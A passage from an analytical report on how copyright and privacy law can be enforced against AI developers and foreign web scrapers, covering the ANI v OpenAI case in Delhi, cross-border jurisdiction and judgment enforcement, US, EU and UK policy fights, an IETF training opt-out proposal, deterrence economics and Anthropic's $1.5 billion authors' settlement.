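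Justice Amit Bansal rejected the objections on 24 July 2026. ANI has its main office in Delhi, and India's Copyright Act lets an owner sue where it does business. OpenAI also marketed ChatGPT to people in Delhi and generated the disputed answers for users there. On training, AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains that the judge treated storage on American servers as the "terminal step" in a chain that began with access to the articles from India. He relied partly on a 2022 decision that made Telegram disclose who was sharing pirated study materials, even though Telegram kept the data abroad. He reasoned that if foreign servers were a complete defence, infringers could avoid Indian law by choosing where to put their servers.

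That is a serious objection to OpenAI's position, which would let a developer train in whichever country has the weakest copyright law. But the judge's approach is awkward too, because a training set includes pages from nearly every country. If access to a page is enough for a country's law to apply, one training run in Texas may have to comply with the copyright laws of all those countries. The answers ChatGPT gives in India are a firmer basis for applying Indian law, because OpenAI chose to offer its service there.

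These findings were provisional, and AZB & Partners note that the judge left for trial the question of whether Indian law governs every part of training abroad. The judge also refused ANI an injunction. He thought storing freely available articles for training was probably fair dealing, the Indian counterpart of fair use. ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not. It had also offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, so money could compensate it later.

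Both ANI and OpenAI have challenged the order. ANI's appeal was due for hearing on 5 December 2026, according to Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. OpenAI filed its challenge to the finding on overseas training on 21 November, and Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) gives the same hearing date for it.

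### Bringing foreign scrapers before American courts

An American court can hear almost any claim against a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in the court's state. Foreign scraping firms rarely meet that test, so a website's owner has to show a narrower connection. The firm must have deliberately directed its activity at the state, the claim must relate to that activity, and it must be reasonable to make the firm defend itself there.

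Federal claims, such as those under the CFAA or section 1201, are somewhat easier to bring. If no single state's courts have power over a foreign defendant, a federal rule lets the judge count the defendant's connections with the whole country. In *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), a Japanese film producer used this rule against the operators of a video site based in Hong Kong. Most of the site's viewers were in Asia, but the operators had rented servers in Utah, which made the site load faster for Americans. The Ninth Circuit held that this helped show they had aimed the site at the United States.

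A foreign scraper that rents American servers or sells data to American customers runs a fairly high risk of having to defend itself in the United States. The risk is less certain for a firm whose only connection to the country is that it copied an American website. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that harming somebody who lives in a state is not enough by itself to give that state's courts jurisdiction. Some trial judges accept that reaching into a company's servers in California is conduct aimed at California, while others regard a server's location as accidental.

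A court can hear a case against a foreign scraper that has consented to its jurisdiction. Large platforms often name a court in their terms of service, and a scraper that opens an account has usually agreed to those terms. This gives scrapers another reason to collect data without logging in.

The website must also notify the defendant of the lawsuit. This can take many months under the treaty that governs sending court papers abroad, but American judges sometimes allow email if the defendant is hard to find. Reddit's lawsuit over scraped search results names a Lithuanian company, Oxylabs, and AWMProxy, which Reddit describes as a former Russian botnet. A company that sells its services openly, as Oxylabs does, has a reason to hire lawyers and respond. If a defendant does not respond, the judge can enter a default judgment, which is worth little unless the website can find assets to seize.

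### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

As a rule, courts in common law countries, such as Britain, the United States and India, do not enforce another country's penal laws. The two leading cases come from one nineteenth-century dispute. Henry Attrill was a director of a New York company that borrowed $100,000 from Collis Huntington. He had signed a certificate falsely stating that the company's capital was fully paid, and a New York statute made directors who did this personally liable for the company's debts. Huntington won a judgment against Attrill in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland and Ontario.

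Attrill argued in both places that the New York statute was penal. The US Supreme Court (1892) and the Privy Council in London (1893), then the highest court for Canadian cases, disagreed. They asked whether the law punished a wrong against the public or gave a remedy to the person harmed. The statute was harsh, but the money went to a creditor whom the false certificate might have misled. Courts outside New York could therefore enforce the judgment.

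A privacy regulator's fine fails this test, because it is meant to punish and the government keeps the money. American statutes give the same result. Recognition of foreign judgments is mainly governed by state law, and most states have adopted one of two uniform acts on foreign awards of money. Both acts exclude taxes, fines and other penalties. Clearview's home states, New York and Delaware, have each adopted the newer one.

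The rule makes sense because a court that collected foreign fines would be using its own state's power to enforce another government's policies, and would have to decide which governments deserved that help. Few Americans would want a New York judge to collect a fine that an authoritarian state had imposed on a newspaper. But the same rule also protects a company that has ignored a democracy's ordinary privacy order. Governments could make exceptions by treaty, but no general treaty covers the collection of privacy fines.

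### When courts enforce foreign damages

Private damages are much easier to collect abroad than fines because a court can treat them as a debt between two parties. In a French copyright dispute, Alan Wofsy, a San Francisco publisher, reproduced photographs of Picasso's works without permission from Yves Sicre de Fontbrune, who owned the rights. French courts ordered Wofsy to pay him €2 million for disobeying an earlier ban on copying. The award resembled a fine, but in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that California could recognise it, largely because the money went to the owner and protected his private rights.

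France has no general fair use defence, so Wofsy also argued that enforcing the award would violate American public policy. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2022 because it seriously doubted that his copying was fair use. An AI company would have a better argument if American courts held that its training was fair use. A European publisher that won a large award over training might then be unable to collect it in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

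The court that made the award must also have had proper power over the defendant. English courts normally require the defendant to have been present in the foreign country, taken part in the case or agreed to the foreign court. In *Adams v. Cape Industries* (1990), about 200 people injured by asbestos could not collect a Texas judgment from an English company that had stayed away from the trial. Canadian courts enforce foreign judgments more readily. In *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003), Canada's Supreme Court enforced a Florida judgment of roughly C$800,000 against people from Ontario who had not defended a case over land they had sold for US$8,000.

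A scraper with all its money in England has a reason to ignore a foreign lawsuit, since taking part could make the judgment enforceable at home. Chinese courts instead require a treaty or reciprocity with the country where the judgment was made. They have recognised some American commercial judgments since 2017, so a judgment against a Chinese company is not necessarily worthless.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make civil judgments easier to enforce abroad. It covers the EU, the UK and a few other countries, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. It is of limited use to website owners because it excludes intellectual property, privacy and administrative matters, and so doesn't cover copyright awards, GDPR compensation awards or regulators' fines. A judgment for breach of a website's terms could qualify if the owner could prove that the scraper had agreed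 to them. Within the EU, a separate regulation does cover copyright awards, so a German publisher can enforce one against a company in Ireland.

Some private awards are harder to collect than others. The convention lets a court refuse to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss, and a British statute bars courts from enforcing judgments that multiply the loss, such as triple damages. American statutory damages do not depend on proven loss, so a foreign judge may see a large total as punishment. An injunction can be more useful than money because it would stop the scraping, but the American uniform acts do not apply to foreign injunctions.

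Europeans whose photographs are in Clearview's database might therefore have a better chance of getting money from the company than their regulators do. The GDPR gives individuals a right to compensation, and EU law lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of large groups. A New York court would not have to reject such an award on the ground that it was a fine. But the claimants would have to prove harm, and Clearview would argue that a European court had no power over it. That argument is less useful to OpenAI, because it has appeared in the Ontario and Delhi cases and has customers in Canada and India.

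### Pressure that needs no foreign court

A court or regulator can often act against something or somebody within its own borders instead. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Means of pressure | How it works | Who it reaches | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assets | A court seizes property, bank balances or money that local customers owe | Companies with a local subsidiary or paying customers | Companies that keep and earn their money elsewhere |
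| Market access | A regulator orders a company to withdraw its service, or has others block it | Makers of chatbots and apps who want local users | Firms that only collect data, and developers who do not need that market |
| Local customers | A court or regulator penalises whoever buys or uses the scraped data | Foreign suppliers that depend on well-known buyers | Developers that scrape for themselves, and suppliers with buyers elsewhere |
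| Managers | A court or regulator fines or prosecutes the people in charge | Executives who live, travel or own property there | Unidentified operators, and managers who stay away |

In 2024, Brazil made X pay fines without the involvement of any American court. X had refused to block certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. A Supreme Court judge had X blocked across the country, and the court took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from bank accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controlled. X paid the rest of its fines and was back online in October. Taking Starlink's money was the most doubtful step, because Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders, and many courts would have required much stronger evidence before making it pay X's fines.

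The threat of losing access to a market is strong against a company that sells a popular chatbot. In January 2025 Italy's Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after they had told it that EU law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and an order to an app store cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The EU's power to restrict models under the AI Act has a similar weakness. Blocking a service also takes it away from all its users, so it is a disproportionate response to a minor breach.

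Acting against customers works better when the public has never heard of the scraping firm. Reddit may never collect anything from AWMProxy, but it can sue Perplexity, an American company, for using scraped data. Sweden similarly fined its own police for using Clearview. The supplier keeps its past earnings, but it may lose future sales if its buyers have to pay fines or damages over its scraping.

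Managers' legal risk depends on where they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and a judge barred him from leaving the country for months. That investigation was about crimes by Telegram's users, not scraping, and civil courts rarely have comparable powers over executives.

The Singapore company in the earlier example has no Canadian office, users or customers. It rents its servers in Brazil, so the newspaper could not seize them. If the company released a chatbot in Canada, a court could seize the money it earned there. If it sold the scraped articles to a developer in Toronto, the newspaper could sue the developer.

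## Political obstacles to enforcement

Only governments can fine an AI developer or block its chatbot, and they have reasons not to act against AI companies even when a crawler has probably broken the law. A publisher can bring its own lawsuit, but it cannot stop a legislature from changing the law during the case.

### Why a government might hold back

Governments compete for data centres and research jobs, so a minister who strictly enforces copyright or privacy law risks being blamed if an AI company invests elsewhere. The benefit of enforcement is spread over thousands of websites whose owners may never notice it. Scott Farquhar, who chaired Australia's technology lobby, argued in 2025 that a copyright exception for AI could bring in billions of dollars of foreign investment. The Australian government ruled out an exception that October. A year later, leaked slides showed officials testing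 opt-out schemes, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

The other common argument against enforcement is rivalry with China. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost fair use. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, and its comparison leaves out the option of American companies paying for the data. But officials who see AI as a national security matter find the argument hard to ignore.

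A country that hosts many AI companies also has a selfish reason to be lenient. American developers copy pages from all over the world, so the United States gets much of the profit while foreign publishers bear part of the cost. Ireland is in a similar position within the EU because many of these companies have their European headquarters there. This motive doesn't prove favouritism, and the Irish regulator did take X to court over Grok.

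### What the Trump administration thinks about paying

President Trump said in July 2025 that an AI company could not be expected to pay for every article or book its models learned from, and that China was not paying. Two months earlier he had fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, a day after the office released a draft report concluding that some commercial AI training would not be fair use. The White House did not cite the report as the reason, and Perlmutter challenged her dismissal in court.

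The administration set out a more careful position in the non-binding legislative recommendations it sent to Congress on 20 March 2026. It believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it accepts that others disagree and wants the courts to decide. It also suggested that Congress could let rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, provided that the legislation did not say when a developer needs a licence.

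Leaving the question to the courts is a reasonable policy, and it has not protected every developer. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement and Thomson Reuters' appeal victory over Ross both came after Trump's speech. Not all Republicans agree with him, either. In July 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. But the administration's view does make it unlikely that a federal agency will take the publishers' side on its own initiative.

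### Overriding the states

American states have been more willing than the federal government to regulate AI, and the administration has put much of its effort into trying to stop them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to suspend most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the March framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that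 federal law implicitly preempts state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

EPIC has the stronger argument about the president's power. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some federal money, but it cannot repeal a state statute. Federal pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices.

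Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and the leading proposal has become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Their narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed also preserving any state law that is more protective than the federal one.

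New York's stealth crawler bill would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, since a duty to name a crawler has little to do with any of those areas. The federal text concerns transparency about risk, not transparency in general, though a company could argue that it covers the bill. The Justice Department's task force is a more immediate threat because it can sue without waiting for Congress.

The midterm elections of November 2026 made a sweeping federal override of state AI laws less likely. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict.

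### Trade threats against European rules

The administration has also tried to protect American technology companies from foreign regulators. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. That August he repeated the threat and said he might also limit exports of advanced chips.

The threats became more specific after the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The US Trade Representative named European companies, including Spotify, SAP and the AI developer Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in America if the EU did not change course. A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, among them Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act.

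In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. This made sudden retaliation harder, but Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 still allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair foreign practices.

These disputes were about taxes, competition and online platforms, not scraping. But the US government would see a large AI Act fine on OpenAI or Google over copyright in much the same way, and the officials deciding on the fine will know that US retaliation could hurt European carmakers. So far the threats have not stopped the Commission from acting. It fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising in September 2025, months after the memorandum, and then fined X. It is impossible to observe whether the threats have kept the Commission from opening other cases.

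### The EU loosens its own rules

European governments also have doubts about how much they regulate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports an advertised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The amendments to the AI Act are now law, while those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

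| Subject | Commission's proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | Delay the rules that were due to apply in August 2026 | Adopted: December 2027 for stand-alone systems, August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Copyright duties of general-purpose models | No change | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI training on personal data | State in the GDPR that legitimate interests can justify it | Member states agree; Parliament has not taken a position |
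| Definition of personal data | Narrow it | Member states want to keep the existing definition |

The political deal on the AI Act came on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved it on 16 June and the member states held their final vote on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker. Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* quotes Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the member states, calling it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Website owners lost nothing directly, because the delay in the deal did not postpone the Commission's enforcement powers, as the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery stressed.

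The GDPR amendment could matter much more. Developers already rely on legitimate interests as a legal ground for training, subject to the GDPR's balancing test. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that this ground is available for developing and operating AI, with safeguards including extra transparency and an unconditional right to object.

The member states agreed their version in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), noyb complains that the new text makes almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful. noyb says the Council's safeguards only refer to duties already in the GDPR, such as the ordinary right to object. That right is of little use to people who have never heard of the company holding their data.

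noyb probably overstates the change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German explainer, reports that the text still refers to Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the provision that contains the balancing test. A regulator could argue that the test therefore still applies in each case. But the amendment would tell courts that legislators regard AI training as a normal use of personal data, and a regulator would find it harder to repeat the Italian finding that OpenAI had trained without an adequate legal basis. Clearview would gain less, since face measurements come under the separate restriction on biometric data.

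None of this is settled. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the groups in the European Parliament still far apart in October. KIberblick expects Parliament to reach its position in February 2027, after which it would negotiate with the member states. A regulator considering a fine over scraped training data has some reason to wait for the outcome, and a company under investigation has a strong incentive to encourage the delay.

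### Britain's abandoned exception

British copyright law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on changing this, and its preferred option was an exception that would let companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out, much as Article 4 of the EU directive does. Musicians and authors campaigned against this proposal. Among people who answered the online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% chose the government's option. Respondents were self-selected, so these figures reflect how well the creative industries had organised rather than public opinion.

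Opponents also tried to put crawler rules into a data bill that was already before Parliament. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted by 145 to 126 for amendments from Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer. They would have required crawler operators to:

- follow UK copyright law if their models had a link to the UK, wherever the copying took place,
- disclose each crawler's name, its purposes, the legal entity responsible and anyone who received the data,
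- reveal which copyrighted works they had scraped, and
- make sure that refusing an AI crawler did not harm a site's position in search results.

The Information Commissioner would have enforced these duties. The package would have let small publishers refuse Google's AI products without disappearing from its search results. It was more ambitious than the later New York and federal crawler bills, which do not deal with search rankings. Like those bills, it would have been weak against operators that nobody could identify.

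The government, which had a large majority in the House of Commons, removed the amendments, arguing that it should finish its consultation before legislating. The Lords responded with narrower versions that would have made ministers write transparency regulations, and passed one by 272 votes to 125 in May. The Commons rejected each of them, once on the ground that the change would cost public money. The Lords are unelected and by convention eventually give way to the Commons, which they did in June. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government only to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI.

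The government published both on 18 March 2026 and announced that the opt-out exception was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose another. In August it responded to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, by promising not to change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were "workable". It was still reviewing what developers could reasonably disclose. By October it was unclear which minister was responsible for the subject, a question that Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, raised in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026).

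British publishers therefore kept a strict law but gained no new way to enforce it. Tobitt notes that the transparency bill they now support is unlikely to pass without government backing. Further delay does little harm to a developer that trains its models in another country.

### Who wants controls on crawlers?

The politics are complicated because groups that usually oppose large technology companies often resist publishers' proposals for disclosure and payment. They do so because archives, researchers and small start-ups use crawlers too. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, an EFF article republished by Techdirt, Noble (2026) accepts that publishers' fears about income are understandable, but objects to giving websites "veto power" over investigations, archiving and accessibility tools in order to control AI companies.

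Large platforms scrape other sites while trying to stop others from scraping theirs. Google has crawled the web for decades and sued SerpApi for scraping its search results. Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* (2025) accuses it of trying to "pull up the ladder" behind it, while agreeing that SerpApi's conduct looked bad. Google responds that its own crawlers identify themselves and obey robots.txt, whereas SerpApi uses fake names. That is a real difference, though few sites can realistically turn Google's crawlers away.

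Other platforms are in a weaker position to object to scraping because they or their owners have used similar methods. Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram after paying the same company to scrape other websites. X went to court over the copying of its posts, but xAI, which now owns X, ran a fetcher that posed as an ordinary browser.

American developers also object when Chinese companies train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Publishers find this complaint hypocritical coming from companies that trained on their articles without asking. The cases differ in law because an account holder has accepted terms that forbid the practice, and a visitor to a public page usually has not.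 Still, the complaint makes it politically awkward for the same companies to argue that anyone may train on whatever a server sends out.

Disagreements between publishers and civil liberties groups slow legislation. A bill that satisfies publishers tends to lose the support of civil liberties groups, and one with enough exemptions to satisfy those groups may leave loopholes that an AI company can use.

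### The fight over a standard opt-out

Some of the same groups are arguing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, including the one for robots.txt. Nearly two years ago, the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to give websites a standard way to state how AI companies may use their pages. The standard's wording matters in Europe, where a machine-readable objection can remove a company's right to mine a site for data.

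On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a proposal of his own, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all announced support for it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, reuses the existing format of robots.txt. Instead of naming a crawler, the site names a purpose:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A company that supports the signal would keep the site's pages out of training, whichever of its crawlers fetched them. An older crawler would read the first line as the name of another bot and ignore the rule, so adding it does no harm. Publishers would no longer have to keep a list of every training crawler.

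In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) points out that the proposal has no official status. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the working group had already adopted two others. If the four companies use this one anyway, it may become the standard in practice. Cooper also finds it notable that the draft has no setting for search, even though it is supported by Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole search market. A site still has no single rule that allows search but refuses training. The working group has mostly agreed on definitions of training and search, but it is still divided over "inference", which covers fetching a page to answer a user's question, the use that worries many publishers most.

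*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that publishers' representatives criticized the draft opt-out signal. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objected that the draft treats silence as permission. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that represents websites, called it "window dressing" because the four companies had not promised to stop buying data from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the signal. Anthropic is introducing it now, OpenAI promises to introduce it within months, and Google promises to do so in 2027.

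Abu-Fadel also reports that 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt. This low share is weak evidence that the crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler needs to read it only about once a day before fetching thousands of pages.

Bannister's criticism is the most important one for enforcement. Still, the signal could help a European publisher in court, because a developer that has announced support for it would struggle to claim that its software could not read the publisher's objection.

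EFF dislikes the whole project for nearly the opposite reason. Noble warns that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries and so restrict lawful crawling. She also worries that sites could use Web Bot Auth, the system of signed requests that the IETF is working on, to admit only bots that had paid.

### Would strict enforcement only move the scraping?

Opponents of strict rules often argue, with good reason, that they achieve nothing because developers will copy and train in a more lenient country. A company can rent servers for a crawler abroad within minutes, and public pages load there just as well. Japan has allowed commercial data analysis of copyrighted works since 2019, unless the use unreasonably harms the copyright owner, and Singapore has a similar law. Proving where a developer trained its model can also be hard, as Getty found when it sued Stability AI.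 Moving abroad may not reduce a company's sales, since people in Manchester can use a model trained in Virginia or Tokyo. If developers leave, the strict country loses jobs and its publishers still lose readers.

Electricity, chips, investors and skilled staff seem to matter far more than copyright exceptions in deciding where companies train their models. Japan and Singapore have lenient copyright laws, but the leading developers are mostly in China and the United States, where the law is unsettled and damages can be enormous. Anthropic stayed in San Francisco after its copyright settlement. A small difference in law might still decide between two otherwise similar sites for a data centre.

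Moving also helps only if the strict country's rules depend on where the copying happens. A country can instead regulate what companies sell there, as the AI Act's copyright duties do, although scholars disagree about how far those duties cover foreign training. British law may move in the same direction. Getty took its argument that an imported model can be an "infringing copy" to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A developer can avoid rules on what it sells only by giving up its customers in the country, a much bigger sacrifice than renting servers elsewhere.

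The relocation argument is therefore persuasive about firms that only collect data, and about developers that publish their models' weights and do not need local customers. It is a poor excuse for not acting against the makers of popular chatbots, who have offices, users and income in the countries whose websites they copy. Market size also matters. Few developers would give up the EU over a copyright rule, but some might delay a product in Britain or Australia, or threaten to, and governments there have to guess whether such threats are serious.

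## Whether penalties outweigh the gain from scraping

A developer that stays in a country with strict rules may still break them if that costs less than complying. The cost it expects depends on the size of the penalty and how likely the developer is to pay it.

### The deterrence model

Economists usually analyse this kind of decision with a model that Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made standard. A company considering whether to scrape a site compares its gain, *g*, with the expected penalty, which is the penalty *F* multiplied by the probability *p* that the company will pay it. If the company cares only about money, it will leave the site alone when

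*p* × *F* > *g*

For a crawler, *p* is the product of the probabilities of four enforcement steps: identifying the operator, finding that it broke a law, having legal power over it and getting it to pay. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, because the steps are related. For example, a company that sells a chatbot under its own name is easier to identify than an anonymous scraper and more likely to have a bank account within a court's reach.

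Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, since nobody has measured the real ones. The product of these numbers is 0.05, so the operator has a one in 20 chance of paying, and *F* must be more than 20 times *g* to deter it. If scraping is worth $10 million to the operator, the penalty must exceed $200 million.

If websites could always identify the operator, *p* would double to 0.1 and the necessary penalty would fall to $100 million. Better identification can therefore deter scraping as much as doubling the fine. For a company such as OpenAI, which is well known, has American offices and can pay, the main doubt is often whether it broke any law. If there is a 50% chance that it did and the other three steps are certain, the penalty only has to exceed twice the gain.

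Penalising the wrong company also weakens deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in their survey, *law, public enforcement of*. If a developer has a 1% chance of paying for somebody else's crawler even when it never touches the site, and scraping raises that risk to 5%, then scraping adds only four percentage points. To deter scraping, the penalty *F* must then exceed 25 times the gain *g*. This is a realistic worry because crawlers can easily use another company's name.

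In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if an act causes harm *h* and the offender has a fixed probability *p* of having to pay, the optimal fine is *h*/*p*, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If a crawler costs a website $1,000 and *p* is 0.05, the fine should be $20,000. A developer that gains more than $1,000 will scrape anyway, and in their model it should, because its gain exceeds the harm. Many publishers would reject that conclusion because they want the right to refuse, and copyright ordinarily gives owners that right regardless of what the copier would gain.

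### What is scraping worth?

The gain from scraping a site is whatever the developer would lose by obeying the site's refusal. If the developer would otherwise have bought a licence, the gain is roughly the fee it saved. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists some reported prices. Meta agreed to pay News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's deals with the publisher of the Times of India and with the Indian Express Group could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. With *p* at 0.05, deterring a year of unlicensed use would take penalties of more than $1 billion for News Corp's content, $100 million for the Times of India publisher's and $60 million for the Indian Express Group's.

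These fees are a rough guide at best. They may also pay for prompt delivery of new articles and permission to display them, which a scraper doesn't get. The law affects them too, because a developer certain that training was fair use would offer less.

Most websites will never receive such an offer. Leaving out any one of them would hardly make a language model worse, so a small penalty might persuade a developer to skip a particular blog. But developers make a single decision about crawling the whole web, and they gain enormously from crawling it.

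### Penalties compared with Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The third-quarter figure averages about $185 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic took, at that rate, to bring in revenue equal to each of several penalties.

| Penalty or payment | Calculation | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
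|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's judgment against hiQ | Fixed sum | $500,000 | 4 minutes |
| New York bill, one violation lasting the quarter | $15,000 × 92 | $1.38 million | 11 minutes |
| AI Act maximum, at the 2025 rate of revenue | 3% × $1.4 billion × 4 | $168 million | 22 hours |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | Fixed sum | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| AI Act maximum, at the 2026 rate of revenue | 3% × $17 billion × 4 | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

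New York's proposed penalty of $15,000 a day equals about seven seconds of Anthropic's revenue. If a court counted 500 news sites separately, the penalty would be $7.5 million a day, or 4% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

The two AI Act figures differ so much because the Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so a fine based on the earlier figure would be much smaller relative to the company's revenue by the time it had to pay. (Multiplying one quarter by four only approximates a year's turnover.) Turnover-based fines work better against a mature company such as Google.

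Despite this revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a $2 billion fine would have made that loss much larger.

Comparing the penalty with a company's revenue can also mislead, because in the model the company weighs the penalty against its gain from breaking the rule. Even a very rich company should identify its crawler if hiding the name earns it less than the expected fine. The New York bill's penalty of about $5.5 million for a year-long violation is far too small to protect articles worth $50 million a year. It could protect a local newspaper whose articles are worth $100,000 if the chance of the company having to pay were above 2%.

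### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers is the largest payment so far by an AI developer over its training data. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement of an American copyright case.

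The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. To qualify, each book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. Judge Alsup's fair use ruling did not protect these pirated books. Websites received nothing for their pages under the settlement.

The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that this is four times the $750 minimum for statutory damages. At the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement, Anthropic would have owed $72.4 billion for the same works, so it paid about 2% of the maximum. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that Anthropic had said it faced more than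 $1 trillion in damages. The maximum for all seven million pirated files would be roughly that much, but the settlement does not cover most of those files.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed payment for 91.3% of works, whereas participation in class actions is typically below 10%. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026 and cover about 70% of each award. The rest depends on Anthropic's last instalment. The agreement let the company pay $600 million in two early stages and $900 million later, with interest.

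Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It could keep the copies it had scanned from printed books. The agreement exempts files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve, which may matter because some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing. The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete a model. Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released language models was trained on either collection.

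The agreement settles only claims about copying up to 25 August 2025. Anthropic received no licence for future training, and authors can still sue if a model reproduces their books.

Anthropic's settlement was a large penalty for piracy. It paid $3,000 for each pirated book, which is 150 times the price of a printed copy if a copy costs $20. Even with only a 1% chance of getting caught, a developer facing that penalty would expect to pay $30 a book, so buying the books would be cheaper. The plaintiffs said the outcome put "all AI companies on notice", which is fair for companies that might use pirate libraries. It is a much weaker warning to companies that crawl open web pages, because they may have a fair use defence and most of the pages have no registered copyright.

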